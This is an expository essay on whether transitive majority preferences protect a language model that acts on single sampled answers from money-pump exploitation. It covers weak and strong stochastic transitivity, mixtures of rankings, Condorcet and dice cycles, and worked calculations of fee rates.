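# Whether transitive majority preferences protect an AI system that acts on a single sample

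## Sampled choices, majority preferences and the money pump

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that leaves the agent with what it first held but less money. Economists and philosophers use the idea to argue that preferences should be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The argument assumes that the agent's preferences don't change. Large language models fit this assumption poorly, because a model given the same choice a hundred times may pick A seventy times and B thirty times.

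The most common answers such a model gives for each pair of options may still form a consistent ranking, with A above B above C and no cycle. But a deployed system usually draws one answer per decision and acts on it, while the ranking describes many answers taken together. It is therefore not obvious whether the ranking protects the system from a money pump.

### How a language model produces an answer

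A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and the user sees one sample from it.

The randomness comes from a number generator, whose starting value, the seed, determines the draw. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, put choices between gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama models. They ran every question under ten different seeds and set the seed before each trial, so that no choice could influence the next. The answers varied with the seed. These trials resemble single-sample deployment, in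 which a system draws one answer for each decision and acts on it, with no vote and no memory of earlier draws.

Operators can turn the variation up or down with a setting, the temperature. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Only the ratio between two tokens matters for a choice between two options, and that ratio is exp((z_A − z_B) / T). Here is a worked example, with invented numbers, for an answer that is one token long. Suppose that at T = 1 the odds of A against B are 7 to 3, so A comes up 70% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 49 to 9, and A's share rises to about 84%. Doubling it takes their square root, about 1.53 to 1, and the share falls to 60%. As T approaches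 zero, A's share approaches 100%, and most software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top token every time.

So for one-token answers, temperature changes the size of a majority but never its direction. This need not hold when a model writes out some reasoning before it answers, because many different texts lead to A and many lead to B, and taking the likeliest token at each step need not lead to the answer that most draws would reach. A temperature of zero also doesn't remove the effect of wording (everything in the prompt that can change while the options stay the same). Song and colleagues report that even minor changes in how they presented a choice could produce very different output.

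### Choice probability and majority preference

Suppose a purchasing system must choose between suppliers A and B. Its operator draws 100 answers to the same prompt, and 70 of them pick A. The choice probability P(A over B) is the chance that one fresh sample picks A over B, and the operator's best estimate of it is 0.70. P(B over A) is 1 − P(A over B), so its estimate is 0.30.

With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so the true probability is roughly between 0.61 and 0.79. That whole range is above one half, so the operator can be fairly confident that A is majority-preferred to B, meaning that P(A over B) exceeds one half. If A had won 52 to 48, the operator could not be confident of this.

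This definition of preference long predates language models. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) observed that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly don't always choose the same one, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. He attributed this to fluctuations in how they evaluate the options, and proposed counting x as preferred to y only when a person chooses x more than half the time.

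The definition counts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike as majority preferences, although a system that acts on single draws will behave very differently in the two cases. It also does not identify where the variation comes from. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that if a population picks A over B 60% of the time, every person in it may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of them may always choose A and the others never. Similarly, a model's answers can be read as noise around one ranking or as a mixture of rankings, in which each answer comes from one complete ranking drawn at random from several. Song and colleagues make no claim about any process behind the answers and treat the probabilities only as measurements of how consistent the output is.

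### When majorities form a ranking

With three or more options, the majority preferences may or may not fit together. The condition under which they do is weak stochastic transitivity, or in plainer words, transitive majorities:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2,

for every choice of A, B and C among the options. Take P(A over B) = 0.70, P(B over C) = 0.60 and P(A over C) = 0.55. A beats B, B beats C, A beats C, and the condition holds. Si gives the standard example of failure, with probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for the same pairs. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A two times out of three, and the majorities run in a circle.

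Majority preferences are transitive if and only if some ranking of the options agrees with every majority. Song and colleagues express this ranking by assigning each option a number u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when P(A over B) ≥ 1/2. It is easy to show that such numbers imply transitivity. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), so P(A over C) is also at least 1/2.

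For the other half, with a finite list of options, let u(X) be the number of options that X beats or ties with, counting X itself. If X beats or ties with Y, then by weak stochastic transitivity X also beats or ties with everything that Y beats or ties with, so u(X) is at least as large as u(Y). If X loses to Y, then by the same reasoning Y's count includes everything in X's count, plus Y itself, so u(Y) is strictly larger. So u(X) is at least as large as u(Y) exactly when X beats or ties with Y. In the example with 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the counts are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

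Apart from a minor exception for exact ties, having no cycle of strict majority preferences is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity. Si describes a case in which one option splits 50–50 with each of two others, while one of those two beats the other 70–30. The strict majority preferences form no cycle, but weak stochastic transitivity fails. If both ties shift by one percentage point, so that the first option loses 49–51 to each of the others, weak stochastic transitivity holds.

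The condition is easy to satisfy with three options, because six of the eight possible patterns of majorities are rankings. Five options make ten pairs and 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, of which only 5! = 120 are rankings. If coin flips settled the direction of each majority, the result would be a ranking about 12% of the time. A model that satisfies the condition with five or more options therefore shows some real structure, but only in which side of one half each probability falls on.

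People's majority preferences sometimes form a cycle. Tversky built a series of five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, each offering a slightly smaller prize at slightly better odds than the one before. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose first choices suggested a cycle, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions. One participant chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time between neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time between the first and last gambles. Another explained that they went for the money when the odds differed only a little and for the odds when they differed a lot. Tversky could reject weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five of the eight. Because he had selected participants who showed signs of a cycle, the result is evidence that cycles can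 occur but says very little about how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that cyclic majorities don't prove that anyone held a cyclic preference at any single moment, because a mixture of transitive rankings can also produce them.

### The money pump

In the standard argument against cyclic preferences, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A. An exploiter, a counterparty who chooses which trades to offer so as to collect fees, offers C in exchange for A and one dollar. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A. For the same reason, it then trades C and a dollar for B, and B and a dollar for A. The agent now holds A again and is three dollars poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the exploiter can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds cost the agent $300.

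The argument works only if the agent cares enough about each swap to pay for it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends this assumption with the principle that whoever strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so some fee is small enough to pay. That fee may be tiny, and the dollar is used here only for convenience.

The money pump example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers each higher rank to the one just below it, because the prestige outweighs $500, but he prefers assistant professor to full professor, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. He pays the department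 head $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. As he is leaving, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and that this move could be arranged too.

Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. He also doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant the story as a proof about exploitation. Just before telling it, they make a different criticism of Mr. S. They say that a rational person chooses an option to which he prefers no other, and that Mr. S. has no such option because his preferences form a cycle.

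If a language model's majority preferences are transitive, its majority ranking has a top option or a tie for the top, so there is always an option that no other option beats in a vote. This answers the complaint about having nothing to choose, but it does not settle the complaint about paying in circles.

### Accepted trades and a vote nobody takes

The LessWrong post *Money pumping* proves that an agent whose preferences are consistent, complete and continuous is immune to a repeatable money pump if and only if those preferences are transitive. Such a pump is a chain of preferences that leads from A back to A with a strict preference somewhere along the way, and a transitive agent has no such chain. The theorem does not cover a model that acts on a single sample, even if its majority preferences are transitive, because "consistent" means that the agent reverses a preference only under objectively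 different conditions. A model with P(A over B) = 0.70 reverses itself in 30 draws out of 100 under exactly the same conditions. In the discussion below the post, its author adds, without proof, that an agent whose utilities change for no valid reason is completely open to money pumps.

Davidson and colleagues had already noticed that single choices are unreliable evidence of preference. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each might reflect a momentary ranking that is rational. If every choice were a preference, nobody could ever establish how a person ranks more than two things. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that a person has over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. On that view, the majority ranking is plausibly what the model prefers, and the thirty draws for B are noise.

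However, the department head collects $25 each time Mr. S. agrees to a trade, whatever Mr. S. would choose most often. Consider a single-sample system with the transitive majorities from before, P(A over B) = 0.70, P(B over C) = 0.60 and P(A over C) = 0.55. Suppose that its draws are independent and that a one-dollar fee per trade is too small to change these probabilities. The system starts with A. An exploiter offers C for A, which the system accepts with probability 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, then B for C, with probability 0.60, and then A for B, with probability 0.70. The system accepts all three trades with probability 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.189. In about 19 attempts out of 100, it ends up with A again and three dollars less, even though its majority preferences are transitive.

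A voting system draws several answers for each decision and acts on the most common one. With enough answers (hundreds, for a split as close as 45 to 55), it would turn down the first offer almost every time, even with the same model, prompt and probabilities as a system that acts on a single sample.

The money-pump argument is about trades that an agent actually accepts. The transitive ranking comes from a majority vote over samples, which a system that acts on a single sample never takes. Perhaps single samples still follow the ranking closely enough to keep the losses small. If they don't, the ranking may describe the model accurately without protecting whoever is paying the fees.

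## Three separate kinds of consistency in a sampled chooser

A chooser whose answers vary can still be consistent in at least three ways. Its majority answers may form a ranking. Each of its answers may come from some complete ranking, though not always the same one. Or it may follow one ranking nearly every time. These properties are easy to confuse because someone with fixed, transitive preferences has all three. A chooser whose answers vary can have one without the others, and only the third limits how often its next answer will differ from its last.

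### Answers drawn from several rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues tell a story about Jim, a doctoral student who meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two meeting places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the business library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. These majority choices form a cycle, and Jim begins to doubt her rationality. She explains that she picks the place closer to where she teaches that day, which is a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. On any given day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences that day are transitive.

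A language model could behave in the same way. In Example 1, each answer comes from one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, chosen with equal probability.

| Ranking drawn | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Every row is a consistent ranking, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785 for elections, where each ranking belongs to a voter. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. They propose that cycles in language models' choices have a similar origin, because the models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible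 values. They mean only that the models choose as if they held several orderings, and make no claim about the internal mechanism.

In general, a mixture of rankings gives each possible ranking R a probability θ(R), and the choice probabilities follow by addition:

P(A over B) = Σ θ(R), summed over every ranking R that places A above B.

Nothing restricts the weights except that they add up to 1. Even so, not every set of choice probabilities can come from a mixture, because all of them must satisfy the triangle inequality:

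P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, for every choice of A, B and C.

The inequality holds because its left-hand side is the average score of the rankings, and no ranking can score more than 1. A ranking gets one point if A is above B, one point if B is above C, and minus one if A is above C. To score 2, it would need A above B and B above C without A above C, which is impossible. In Example 1, the average is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum.

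With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture. With six or more, a mixture must also satisfy other inequalities.

Passing this test doesn't show that a mixture produced the answers. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, cite work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showing that a chooser with intransitive preferences can pass. For example, suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has all three preferences reversed the rest of the time. Every choice probability is then 1/2, and the left-hand side is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is within the limit even though the chooser's preferences are always cyclic. Butler and Pogrebna also report an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues in which transitive preferences led to violations of the inequalities.

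The choice probabilities also don't determine which mixture of rankings produced them. For example, two different mixtures give probabilities of 0.70 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C. One draws ABC 55% of the time, CBA 25%, CAB 15% and BCA 5%. The other draws ABC 45% of the time, ACB 10%, and BCA, CAB and CBA 15% each.

### Transitive majorities that no mixture can produce

Jim considers switching to the advisor of another student, Bob. Bob's advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that he can't be choosing by distance, however he moves around, even though his choices look much more sensible. If he is closer to B than to A at most 10% of the time, and closer to C than to B at most 10% of the time, then A is closest and C farthest at least 80% of the time. He would therefore have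 to pick A over C at least that often, not 70% of the time.

In Example 2, P(A over B) = P(B over C) = 0.9 and P(A over C) = 0.55. The majorities are transitive because all three agree with the ranking ABC. But no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25 and the triangle inequality allows at most 1. Example 1 is a mixture of rankings without transitive majorities, so neither property implies the other.

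Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same point with different numbers in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, and note that a chooser can satisfy both conditions, either one alone, or neither. The probabilities 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 satisfy both. The probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy neither, because C beats A and the left-hand side is 1.5. Wasson, Song and colleagues also report that with five options, only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture, while 12% have transitive majorities. Fitting a mixture is therefore less common than having transitive majorities, but it doesn't guarantee them.

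What kind of chooser would produce Example 2? Si suggests one possibility, which is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to choose between. If they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage, a buyer may choose almost at random even when one is clearly better for her. Si writes the choice probability as

P(X over Y) = F((u(X) − u(Y)) / c(X, Y)),

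where u is the value of each option, c is the difficulty of comparing the two, and F is an increasing function that turns the result into a probability.

For example, let F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and let A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0. A probability of 0.9 between neighbours requires 1/c = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, so c is about 0.46. A probability of 0.55 between A and C requires 2/c = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so c is about 10. The chooser's ranking stays the same throughout, but A and C are roughly 22 times as hard for it to compare as either neighbouring pair. On this reading, its majority preference for A over C is real, but a single answer still picks C 45% of the time.

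### Cycles from three dice

In the Condorcet cycle, the chooser's whole ranking changes at once. Cyclic majorities can also arise when the options vary independently of one another. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this possibility in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna illustrate it with three investment portfolios, which translate directly into dice:

- Die A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1.
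- Die B has a 3 on every face.
- Die C has the faces 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2.

The higher number wins. A beats B whenever A shows a 4, which is 2/3 of the time. B beats C whenever C shows a 2, also 2/3 of the time. C beats A whenever C shows a 5 (probability 1/3), or when C shows a 2 and A shows a 1 (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). So C beats A with probability 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and the majorities form a cycle.

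Loading the dice can make the three chances equal. If A shows its 4 and C shows its 2 with probability w each, then A beats B with probability w, B beats C with probability w, and C beats A with probability 1 − w². All three are equal when w = 1 − w², which gives w = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Butler and Pogrebna report that this is the highest value the smallest of the three chances can reach. The three majorities in the Condorcet cycle are slightly larger, at 66.7% each.

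Suppose a system gives each option a noisy score and picks whichever scores higher on that draw. If the scores behave like these dice, the system's majorities will be cyclic, even though the noise in each option's score is independent of the noise in the others. No two dice share a number, so one roll of all three always yields a complete ranking. The dice are therefore also a mixture of rankings, and they satisfy the triangle inequality, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/9 = 8/9.

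In Butler and Pogrebna's example, a fund manager rewards whichever broker's portfolio earns most over the year, so a broker who compares two portfolios should pick the one more likely to earn more. A broker who follows this rule picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time. A chooser is therefore protected from a money pump only if its answers agree with a ranking as well as stay the same each time.

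### Strong stochastic transitivity

Most statistical models of noisy choice rule out cyclic majorities by assumption. They give each option a fixed score, add independent noise of the same kind to both scores, and predict that the higher total wins. The dice break the assumption that the noise is of the same kind, since B has no noise at all and A and C have noise of different shapes. When the assumption holds, a bigger gap between two scores always means a more lopsided choice, and the result is strong stochastic transitivity:

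if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ max{P(A over B), P(B over C)}.

The gap from A to C is at least as wide as the gap from A to B or from B to C, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Chawla and colleagues describe as standard in work on language models' preferences, P(A over B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)), where θ is an option's score. The odds therefore multiply. If A beats B by 7 to 3 and B beats C by 3 to 2, then A should beat C by 21 to 6, or about 78% of the time. With the probabilities 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, A beats C only 55% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the majorities are transitive.

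Si gives a real case from an experiment on snacks by Clithero. Participants' choices favoured KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair. KitKat might be hard to compare with fruit snacks, but Si shows that a mix of people with fixed rankings would produce the same figures:

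- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

In Example 2, unlike the snack data, a mixture of fixed rankings can't be the explanation.

A moderate version of the condition roughly requires P(A over C) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities. The snack data satisfy it, since 61% is above 58%, but Example 2 doesn't.

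Any chooser that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity over five or fewer options has transitive majorities and also fits a mixture of rankings. If P(A over C) is at least as large as P(A over B), then P(A over B) − P(A over C) is zero or less, so the left-hand side of the triangle inequality can't exceed P(B over C), which is at most 1. But such a chooser can still give very erratic answers. A system that flips a fair coin for every choice satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because all its probabilities equal 1/2.

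### Why psychologists separated the conditions

Many researchers took the cyclic majorities in Tversky's data as proof that people have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 studies after 1985 that credited him with showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally. They objected that Jim's advisor would also fail Tversky's majority test, even though her ranking is transitive on any given day.

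They also objected that the observed majorities in a small sample can easily form a cycle by chance when someone is nearly indifferent between the options, with choice probabilities close to 1/2. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a corrected test, and only one of the violations he had reported remained statistically significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture of rankings instead. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening for people prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the mixture significantly, and both came from the same student.

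This is good evidence that a mixture describes most people's choices between such gambles. In simulations the test rejected the mixture 76.6% of the time when it was false, but those false cases were drawn at random from all the choice probabilities the mixture rules out. The test would probably detect a mild cycle less often.

Butler and Pogrebna found far more cycles by designing their options to produce them. They modelled 11 sets of three lotteries on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox and gave them to 100 students at the University of Warwick. One set had these lotteries:

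- X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y paid £10 for certain.
- Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

For this set, 59% of the students chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second time. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that random draws from transitive rankings could produce cycles at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%, so such draws can't account for the result. In another set, meant as a control, only 8% chose in a cycle the first time and 4% the second time.

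However, only 26% of the students made the same cycle in this set on both occasions. The most common cycle was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of the choices someone would make by always picking the likelier winner. The dice helped to find lotteries that produce cycles, but they don't explain why people chose as they did.

### What the next draw will be

Psychologists mostly wanted to know whether a person's preferences are transitive underneath the variation. An operator who relies on single samples has a different question, which is how likely the next answer is to match the ranking. Wasson and colleagues use a condition that bears on this directly. For a threshold λ, they require that there is one ranking such that

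P(X over Y) ≥ λ whenever the ranking places X above Y.

With λ = 0.5, the condition is equivalent to having transitive majority preferences, except for ties. The high-certainty condition sets λ = 0.9, so the system follows a single ranking at least nine times in ten on every pair.

The difference between the two thresholds shows up when a system answers the same question twice. If P(A over B) = p, two independent draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.505 at p = 0.55, barely better than chance, and rises to 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.82 at p = 0.9. Transitive majorities and mixtures of rankings both allow p to take any value, so neither determines how often the answer to a given pair will change. The high-certainty condition guarantees that two draws agree with probability at least 0.82.

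The conditions also differ in how often they let single answers form a cycle. Suppose a system makes one independent draw for each of the three pairs, and write p, q and r for P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C). The answers form a cycle in one direction with probability pq(1 − r) and in the other with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)r. Adding these and simplifying gives

chance of a cycle = pq − r(p + q − 1).

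The probability of cyclic answers is 4/9 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 in Example 1 and 0.81 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.37 in Example 2. The system in Example 2 gives cyclic answers more often, even though its majorities are transitive and those in Example 1 are cyclic.

The same formula gives the highest probability of a cycle that each condition allows. If the options are labeled so that p + q is at least 1, a cycle becomes more likely as r falls, so this maximum depends on how low r can go under each condition.

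| Condition | Lowest r it allows | Highest chance of a cycle | Where this happens (p, q, r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive majorities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 |
| Mixture of rankings | p + q − 1 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of p and q | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| High certainty | 0.9 | 1/10 | 1, 1, 0.9 |

For transitive majorities, setting r = 1/2 makes the chance of a cycle pq − (p + q − 1)/2, which is largest when p and q are both 1. For a mixture, the lowest r gives pq − (p + q − 1)². For a fixed sum p + q, this is largest when p = q. It then equals −3p² + 4p − 1, which peaks at 1/3 when p = 2/3. This is slightly above Butler and Pogrebna's 8/27, which excludes the 1/27 chance of a cycle in the reverse direction. For strong stochastic transitivity, setting r = p, where p is the larger of p and q, gives p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. Under high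 certainty, the chance of a cycle is largest when the system always decides two pairs the same way and the third has a probability of exactly 0.9.

In their replication, Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's choices into 20 rounds, with one choice per pair in each round, and counted the cyclic triples. Five gambles make ten triples, so each student had 200 triples in each set of gambles. One student's choices in the second set of money gambles satisfied every triangle inequality, and so fit a mixture of rankings perfectly, yet 49 of the 200 triples were cyclic, close to the 50 that coin flips would produce on average.

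A user of a language model is like someone who sees one of those rounds. Chawla and colleagues note that a model's preferences can therefore look stable in aggregate while individual conversations differ in substance. Wasson and colleagues think a mixture may suit a model that serves people with different moral commitments, but a high-stakes setting governed by a protocol may call for one ranking applied consistently. A purchasing system that pays a fee for each trade is much closer to the second case.

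High certainty does not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.9 satisfy high certainty but violate strong stochastic transitivity, and they also violate the triangle inequality because 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, which exceeds 1. Of these conditions, however, only high certainty limits how often the next answer to any given pair will depart from the ranking. Even with that limit, departures can add up. A system that follows its ranking with probability 0.9 at each decision gets through seven independent decisions without a departure only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time.

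## How much a single-sample system can lose when its majorities are transitive

Each departure from the ranking gives an exploiter something to sell. A system that swaps a better item for a worse one pays a fee for the swap, and it will usually pay another fee to swap back. How quickly these fees add up depends only on the choice probabilities, given three assumptions:

- The system draws a fresh, independent sample for every offer.
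- Every trade carries the same fee, say one dollar, which is too small to change any choice probability. A system that holds A therefore accepts B with probability P(B over A).
- The exploiter knows these probabilities, can supply every item, and may repeat an offer that the system has refused.

The losses below follow from these assumptions by arithmetic. They are worked examples, not measurements of a real system.

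### Two items

Suppose P(A over B) = 0.7, and the exploiter always offers the item the system doesn't hold. The system accepts B with probability 0.3 when it holds A, and accepts A with probability 0.7 when it holds B.

Let m be the average number of offers it takes to get a trade that the system accepts with probability q. The exploiter always makes one offer, and with probability 1 − q it has to start again, so m = 1 + (1 − q)m, which gives m = 1/q. The trade from A to B therefore takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 offers on average and the trade back takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. A round trip takes 4.76 offers and brings in two fees, so the fee rate is

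2 / 4.76 = 0.42 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3.

Over a thousand offers, the system pays about $420 and ends up with either A or B, which it could have done without paying. Two items can't form a cycle, so no test of transitivity could have detected this weakness.

The sample picks A with probability 0.7 whatever the system is holding, so after each offer the system holds whatever its latest sample picked. It pays a fee exactly when two successive samples disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3. If the sample picks A with probability p, the probability of a fee is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. Half of the fees pay for moves to the worse item and half for moves back to the better one, so half of the losing trades look sensible individually.

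### Loops of any length

The same reasoning works for a loop of k trades that returns the system to its starting item. If the system accepts the trades with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_k, the loop takes 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/q_k offers on average and always brings in k fees. So

fee rate = k / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/q_k).

This is the harmonic mean of the acceptance probabilities. One very unlikely trade greatly lowers it, because the exploiter has to wait for the system to accept that trade. With acceptance probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.01, the loop takes 102 offers on average, and the fee rate is 3/102, or about 0.03.

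In the earlier example of transitive majorities, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the exploiter moves the system from A to C to B and back to A. The system accepts these trades with probabilities 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, so the loop takes an average of 2.22 + 1.67 + 1.43 = 5.32 offers, and the fee rate is 3/5.32 ≈ 0.56 fees per offer. The exploiter can repeat refused offers, so it always completes the loop eventually.

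In the other direction, from A to B to C and back to A, the acceptance probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55, and the fee rate drops to 3 / (3.33 + 2.50 + 1.82) ≈ 0.39. Trading back and forth between two items would earn 0.42, 0.48 or 0.495, depending on the pair. The exploiter can't beat 0.56 by combining loops, because any long series of trades breaks up into closed loops with at most k − 1 trades left over. The long-run fee rate is therefore an average of the loops' rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

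In Example 2, where A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time but A beats C only 55% of the time, the same loop has acceptance probabilities of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9. Completing the loop takes an average of 2.22 + 1.11 + 1.11 = 4.44 offers, so the fee rate is 3/4.44 = 0.675. In Example 1, the Condorcet mixture with cyclic majorities, the system accepts each trade in the loop with probability 2/3, so the fee rate is 2/3, or about 0.667. The system with transitive majorities therefore loses slightly faster than the one with cyclic majorities.

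### Agents whose choices never vary

Consider an agent that follows a strict ranking of k items every time. It accepts an item only if that item ranks above the one it holds, so each paid trade moves it up at least one place. It can pay at most k − 1 times, and it pays that often only if it starts with the lowest-ranked item and the exploiter offers the others in ascending order. After that, it holds its favourite item and refuses all further trades. With five items and a one-dollar fee per trade, the agent can lose at most $4.

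Even when a single-sample system's majority preferences form a consistent ranking, there is no limit on how much it can pay over time. After it reaches the top item, it eventually draws a sample that goes against the majority and accepts something worse. It then pays to return to the top, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

An agent with fixed cyclic preferences does worse than either, because it pays on every offer, with no refusals to slow the exploiter down.

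Noise can therefore slow a money pump as well as start one. In Example 1, a voting system that takes enough draws per decision follows the cyclic majorities almost every time, so it pays on nearly every offer. The single-sample system refuses a third of the offers. Both pay three fees per loop, but a loop takes the single-sample system 4.5 offers on average and the voting system about 3.

### The highest fee rate each condition allows

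An operator who knows only that the majorities are transitive can conclude that the fee rate on a loop of k trades is less than k/(k + 1). Every loop includes at least one trade from a higher-ranked item to a lower-ranked one. The system accepts that trade less than half the time, so it takes more than two offers on average. The other k − 1 trades take at least one offer each, so the whole loop takes more than k + 1 offers on average.

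With three or more items, the rate can come as close to this limit as you like if the system nearly always picks each item over the one just below it in the ranking, but picks the top item over the bottom one only slightly more than half the time. For three items with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51, the fee rate is 3 / (1/0.49 + 1/0.99 + 1/0.99) ≈ 0.74, just below the limit of 3/4. For ten items the limit is 10/11, or about 0.91. With only two items the maximum is 1/2, because a system that is undecided about the trade down is equally undecided about the trade back up. Transitive majorities alone therefore guarantee very little, since a system that has them could still pay nearly as often as an agent with fixed cyclic preferences.

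A mixture of rankings has a slightly lower limit. No ranking can agree with all k trades in a loop, because the ranking would then be a cycle, so each agrees with at most k − 1. The acceptance probabilities therefore average at most (k − 1)/k. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the fee rate can't exceed (k − 1)/k. This argument is a special case of McFadden and Richter's condition, which limits the expected payoff from any series of trials to the most that a deterministic chooser could earn. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) restates the condition and then relaxes it to cover choices that only approximately fit a mixture.

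The table gives the limits for three items.

| Condition | Highest fee rate | Acceptance probabilities around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive majorities | 3/4 | 1/2, 1, 1 |
| Mixture of rankings | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 3/5 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| High certainty (0.9) | 1/4 | 1/10, 1, 1 |

Without exact ties, the rates for transitive majorities and strong stochastic transitivity can approach these values but not reach them. A system that has transitive majorities and fits a mixture can pay at a rate of up to 9/14, or about 0.64, with acceptance probabilities near 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4.

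Under strong stochastic transitivity, the exploiter's best loop runs in the opposite direction. The top item must beat the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, so the exploiter can't rely on a nearly even choice between top and bottom. It can move the system down one place at a time, through two nearly even choices, and then from the bottom item straight back to the top. This takes about 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 offers on average and earns three fees, or about 0.6 fees per offer. The other direction earns at most 0.515 fees per offer, when all three majorities are about 58.6%.

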